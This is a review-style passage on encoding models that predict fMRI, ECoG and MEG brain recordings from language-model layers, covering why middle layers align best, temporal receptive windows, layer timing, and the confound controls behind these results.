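An encoding model works much like a probe, but it predicts brain activity instead of a label. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, fitted such models to functional MRI (fMRI) recordings of three people who each heard about 20 hours of podcast stories. fMRI tracks blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. The procedure has four steps:

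1. Feed each word to the language model with at least 256 tokens of context, and save the last token's vector at one layer.
2. Resample the vectors to the scanner's slower rate and add copies delayed by one to four scans, because blood oxygen lags behind neural activity.
3. For each voxel, fit weights that turn these vectors into a prediction of its activity.
4. Predict the activity during stories left out of the fitting, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

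Step 3 uses ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimize:

Σ (yₜ − w · xₜ)² + λ‖w‖²

Here yₜ is the voxel's activity at time t, xₜ holds the vectors from step 2, and λ sets the penalty on large weights, which helps keep the model from fitting noise. The correlation from step 4 is the layer's brain score. These scores are low. The best layers in this study averaged above 0.1, and a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to only 1% of the variation, though recordings are noisy and many voxels have little to do with language.

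A high brain score shows that a layer contains information that varies with brain activity. It doesn't show what that information is, or that the brain computes it the same way. If a voxel becomes more active whenever the speaker talks faster, any layer that reflects the rate of speech will predict the voxel's activity, even if it represents nothing about meaning. In research on vision, *Only Brains Align with Brains* reports that models with equivalent scores for one brain region could still differ sharply in how they matched other regions.

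### How far back the brain uses context

A brain area's temporal receptive window is how far back in time a sight or sound can still affect the area's present response. It corresponds to a layer's context reach. *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex* (2008) measured these windows by showing people silent films forward, backward or cut into pieces and scrambled. Early visual areas responded reliably in every case.

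Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2011), in *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*, applied the method to speech. According to *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation*, a review of this kind of research, their subjects heard a first-person story intact, backward, or with its words, sentences or paragraphs in scrambled order. The researchers measured how closely listeners' fMRI responses rose and fell together. Early auditory cortex responded similarly across listeners however finely the story was scrambled, but some parietal and frontal areas responded reliably only to intact paragraphs in a meaningful order.

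This result depends on the coherence of the text as well as the distance over which an area combines words. Every listener heard the same scrambled version, so an area that only added up the last minute of words could still have responded alike in all of them. The parietal and frontal areas therefore seem to need text that makes sense over a long stretch. Listeners may also have paid less attention to scrambled speech, which could have made their responses less alike regardless of how much context an area uses.

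A model produces the same vectors each time it processes the same text, so tests on models don't need a group of listeners. The word-swap and truncation tests therefore compared a layer's vectors directly, before and after a change in the context. In *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, Sarkar and Howard (2026) came closer to the brain experiment by scrambling the input of a small network called SITHCon.

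SITHCon is a non-transformer network with four layers. Each layer keeps a record of recent input, modeled on time cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus and other regions that fire in sequence after an event. The record is detailed for the last few moments and coarser further back, and it covers the same range of times in every layer. Sarkar and Howard trained the network to classify sequences in a toy language, in which three "letters" form a "word", three "words" form a "sentence", and so on up to 81 letters.

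They then scrambled the input in blocks of 1 to 729 letters, put each layer's responses back in the original order, and compared their pattern over time with that for intact input. Larger blocks preserve more context, so a layer with a short window should recover its usual pattern at a small block size. The block size at which a layer reached half the maximum agreement grew from about 1.2 letters (3^0.2) in layer 1 to about 113 letters (3^4.3) in layer 4.

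Deeper layers can therefore draw on longer stretches of context even if every layer has the same built-in memory. However, the toy language consists entirely of nested units, which strongly favors this outcome. By contrast, in the word-swap tests on transformers, paragraph boundaries had no stronger effect than sentence boundaries.

Sarkar and Howard also describe the deeper layers as more abstract, because some units in layer 4 respond to whole "sentences" or "paragraphs" instead of letters. But each of these units prefers one particular combination of letters, so it represents something larger than a letter without ignoring surface differences.

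### Why middle layers predict the brain best

In many studies, layers near the middle of the model have the highest brain scores. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, explain this with two phases. Layers first build an increasingly rich description of the input (composition), then reduce it to what the model needs for the next word (prediction), losing information that would help predict brain activity.

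In OPT-1.3B, the brain score peaked at layer 17 of 24. The tuned lens's next-word predictions began to improve sharply at the same layer, which is what we would expect if one phase ends there and the other begins. The change was more gradual in Pythia. Across layers of the three OPT models, brain scores also had a correlation of 0.85 with intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which the vectors vary.

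The 2026 follow-up covered six text models from the OPT and Pythia families and three speech models. It also added electrocorticography (ECoG), which records from electrodes placed on the surface of the brain, using data from nine people who heard a 30-minute podcast. The researchers measured dimension on separate text or speech, so the stories themselves couldn't produce a match. They compared dimension with surprisal, the error in predicting the next token from a layer. These are the rank correlations with brain score:

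| Models | Recording | Dimension | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | fMRI | 0.88 | −0.63 |
| Text | ECoG | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| Speech | fMRI | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Speech | ECoG | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| All | fMRI | 0.72 | −0.53 |
| All | ECoG | 0.43 | 0.21 |

A negative correlation with surprisal means that layers with better next-token predictions also had higher brain scores. The layer with the highest brain score was 40% to 70% of the way through each text model. Across all nine models, that layer was at most five layers from where dimension peaked, and usually no more than one.

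These layer profiles are weaker evidence than the correlations suggest. Neighboring layers have similar vectors, so a 24-layer model doesn't provide 24 independent observations. Any two curves that rise toward the middle and then fall will correlate strongly, whatever causes them.

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello therefore also followed Pythia-6.9B from 1,000 to 143,000 training steps. Across layers and saved versions, dimension correlated with brain score at 0.96 for fMRI and 0.64 for ECoG. Some of this correlation is expected because both measures increase as a model learns, so the location of the peaks is more informative. The dimension peak moved during training and settled at layer 13, the same layer as the fMRI peak and one layer after the ECoG peak.

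Their third test changed the brain score directly. They took WavLM, a speech model whose brain scores came mostly from low-level properties of sound, and trained its ninth layer further to predict fMRI recordings. The layer's brain score rose, and so did its dimension and the accuracy of probes that read semantic features from it. This makes it less likely that the curves match by coincidence, but it doesn't show that making a layer more abstract would raise its brain score, because the researchers changed the brain score and measured the other two.

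*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that models tuned to match brain recordings beat otherwise comparable models on linguistic tasks significantly more often than they lost to them (p < 0.001). Models that had lost their match to the brain did somewhat worse than ones that had kept it, but the difference was of borderline significance (p = 0.055).

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello conclude that abstraction of meaning is the main reason for the match between layers and brain recordings. Their probes support this, since semantic information was easiest to read near the peak in dimension. But added context can also raise the dimension, so a layer that combined many words without making them more abstract could have both a high dimension and a high brain score.

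Yang, He and colleagues (2026) also found no link with dimension in a larger group of listeners. Their paper, *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used fMRI recordings of 112 people hearing *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The middle layers of multilingual BERT again predicted the recordings best, but dimension peaked at layer 10 of 12 and didn't follow the brain scores. Most pairs of layers predicted most brain regions about equally well. Early layers didn't consistently match sensory regions, and late layers didn't consistently match regions for more complex processing.

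FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context, matched the brain recordings at least as well overall as multilingual BERT's last layer. Context still contributed something, since the last layer explained variation that BERT's input embeddings missed in 46 of 416 brain regions. The embeddings explained nothing that the last layer missed in any region.

The study gave BERT only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, whereas the OPT and Pythia models had at least 256 tokens. The short context probably reduced the differences between BERT's layers, because the deeper layers had little distant text to use. The researchers also averaged activity over whole regions, which can hide differences between neighboring voxels. Still, GPT-2 and the larger Mistral-7B showed no orderly progression from sensory to higher regions either.

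Brain scores don't always peak in the middle layers. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) found that in decoders they rose steadily with depth.

### Whether deeper layers match later responses

fMRI is too slow to follow the response to a single word, but ECoG can measure changes within a fraction of a second. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, used it to test whether the order of layers matches the order of brain responses. Nine epilepsy patients, who already had electrodes in place for medical reasons, listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words.

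The researchers fitted a separate encoding model for each electrode, each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, and each of 161 time points from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after. They found when each layer best predicted brain activity. In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, layer 22 had the highest average prediction score, but deeper layers tended to peak later, with a correlation of 0.85 between layer number and peak time.

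Two other language areas showed the same order, with correlations of 0.92 in the anterior superior temporal gyrus and 0.93 in the temporal pole. A region near the early auditory cortex showed no clear order. The results were similar with Llama 2.

A correlation measures how consistent the order is but not how large the delays are. In the temporal pole, the peak moved from about 100 milliseconds before the word began, for layer 1, to about 400 milliseconds after it, for layer 48. The peaks were closer together in areas nearer the auditory cortex, which Goldstein and colleagues relate to the brain's hierarchy of receptive windows. But that half-second shift is only about 1.4 words at the podcast's average rate, while Lerner and colleagues found areas that needed whole paragraphs. A long delay in processing one word is also different from using words heard much earlier.

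A decoder's vectors shift from the current word toward the next one, which could explain the order more simply. If the layers were just a changing mixture of the two, their peaks might move later without any shared sequence of processing. To test this, the researchers built 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending the first and last layers in different proportions. The real layers showed a significantly stronger order. This rules out a simple blend, but the shift toward the next word could still contribute to the delays.

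Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path as the human brain*, extended the test to 22 models. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, to record three people as each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They then predicted model activations from the recordings, the reverse of the usual direction. Their "alignment score" is the accuracy of that prediction. The "temporal score" is the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match, calculated over nine layers per model.

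| Comparison | Condition | Temporal score |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, Pythia | 14 million parameters | 0.44 (not significant) |
| Model size, Pythia | 12 billion parameters | 0.96 |
| Context, Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Context, Llama 3.2 3B | 1,000 words | 0.93 |

Most of the gain from context came within the first 50 words. The order did not appear in models with random weights, but it did appear in a trained state-space model and in another model without the standard transformer design. It therefore comes more from training than from attention.

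The effect of context suggests that the timing match depends on more than abstraction. The comparison with human categories showed that abstraction can increase with depth even without informative context. If the order of brain responses followed abstraction alone, some of that order should have remained when the model received only the current word. The temporal score in that case was 0.19, which shows no reliable order, although nine layers are too few to rule out a weak one.

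Across models and context lengths, temporal and alignment scores had a correlation of 0.54. Raugel and colleagues suggest that models predict brain activity better when they follow a sequence of steps similar to the brain's. But a correlation of 0.54 means that one score accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the other. Both scores also rise with model size and context length, so larger models could score higher on both without either one causing the other.

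### Rival explanations and the controls for them

How researchers divide the data can by itself reverse the layer profile. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed fMRI recordings of people reading passages of three or four sentences. Earlier studies had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random. Because brain activity changes slowly, a test sentence's recording resembles those of neighboring sentences, some of which were in the training set.

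With random assignment, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers did best and its middle layers worst. When the researchers kept each passage entirely in one set, the middle layers did best. The layer profiles from these two ways of splitting the data had a correlation of −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. With random assignment, GPT-2 XL also did worse than features that recorded only which sentences were close together in time. The studies that link middle layers to dimension avoid this problem in their fMRI tests because they score predictions on separate stories.

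Keeping passages together doesn't remove the influence of simple properties such as sentence length. To measure it, researchers fit one encoding model with the simple features alone and another that adds the layer's vectors:

unique contribution = R²(simple features + layer) − R²(simple features)

R² is the share of variation that a model explains in new recordings. If the simple features explain 8% and the simple features plus a layer explain 10%, the layer adds only 2 percentage points, even if it explains 9% by itself. Ordinary ridge regression can give too little weight to a single number for sentence length when it is combined with 1,600 numbers from a layer. Feghhi and colleagues therefore used banded ridge regression, which gives each set of features its own penalty.

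An untrained GPT-2 XL explained nothing in the brain recordings beyond the effects of sentence length and the sentence's position in its passage. Its vectors still reflect length because the researchers summed the token vectors in each sentence. Length, position and fixed word vectors accounted for most of the trained model's score, and word senses and context-dependent sentence structure added a little. Hadidi, Feghhi and Song report that, across a wider range of recordings, position and word rate predicted brain activity about as well as trained models did.

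Word rate is a less likely explanation for the timing results. It could raise every layer's score, but there is no obvious reason it would make deeper layers match later responses. Position is harder to dismiss in comparisons between models, since Parra found that decoders' brain scores depended strongly on positional information.

Another concern is that vectors with more independent dimensions give a regression more ways to fit any recording. Both timing studies reduced every layer to 50 dimensions before fitting, and Parra still found a match after a similar reduction. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello tested the concern by giving each word random features. Raising the intrinsic dimension of these features above 150 barely improved their brain score, which leveled off at about 0.04. The best model layers had a lower dimension and scored above 0.1. Cheng and colleagues conclude that high dimension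 is a by-product of useful features rather than the reason those features predict the brain.

A layer might resemble the brain because it is close to predicting the next word, or because training on next-word prediction taught the model useful features that its middle layers represent. The surprisal results are evidence against the first explanation but don't rule out the second. The last layer predicts words best but doesn't have the highest brain score, and when Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello included dimension and surprisal in one statistical model of the fMRI scores, surprisal had almost no effect.

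Raugel and colleagues also tested the role of prediction by grouping words by predictability. The temporal score was 0.92 for the most predictable quarter of words and 0.83 for the most surprising quarter, and the timing of the layers did not differ significantly. *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022) scrambled word order. This leaves information about individual words unchanged, so a drop in brain score must come from worse prediction or from the loss of meaning that depends on several words. The study concludes that prediction and information about individual words do not fully explain the match between models and brains.

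Context length can also distort comparisons between models, because a model given more text may score higher for that reason alone. Giving every model the same number of words removes this advantage, but it doesn't separate context from abstraction within a model, because deeper layers may make more use of the same text. Measuring every layer at several context lengths would help separate the two. If the middle layers still outscored the input embeddings when the model received only single words, context could not fully explain their advantage.

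*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) uses the strictest set of controls. One control shifts the model's vectors in time relative to the recording, which preserves how smoothly they change but breaks their connection to the words. Others use random features with the same number of dimensions or the same smoothness over time. None of the model results in three sets of ECoG and MEG recordings passed every test. But only 35 of the 414 prediction scores were above zero even before the comparison with controls, so the failure is weak evidence about encoding models that predict new recordings well.
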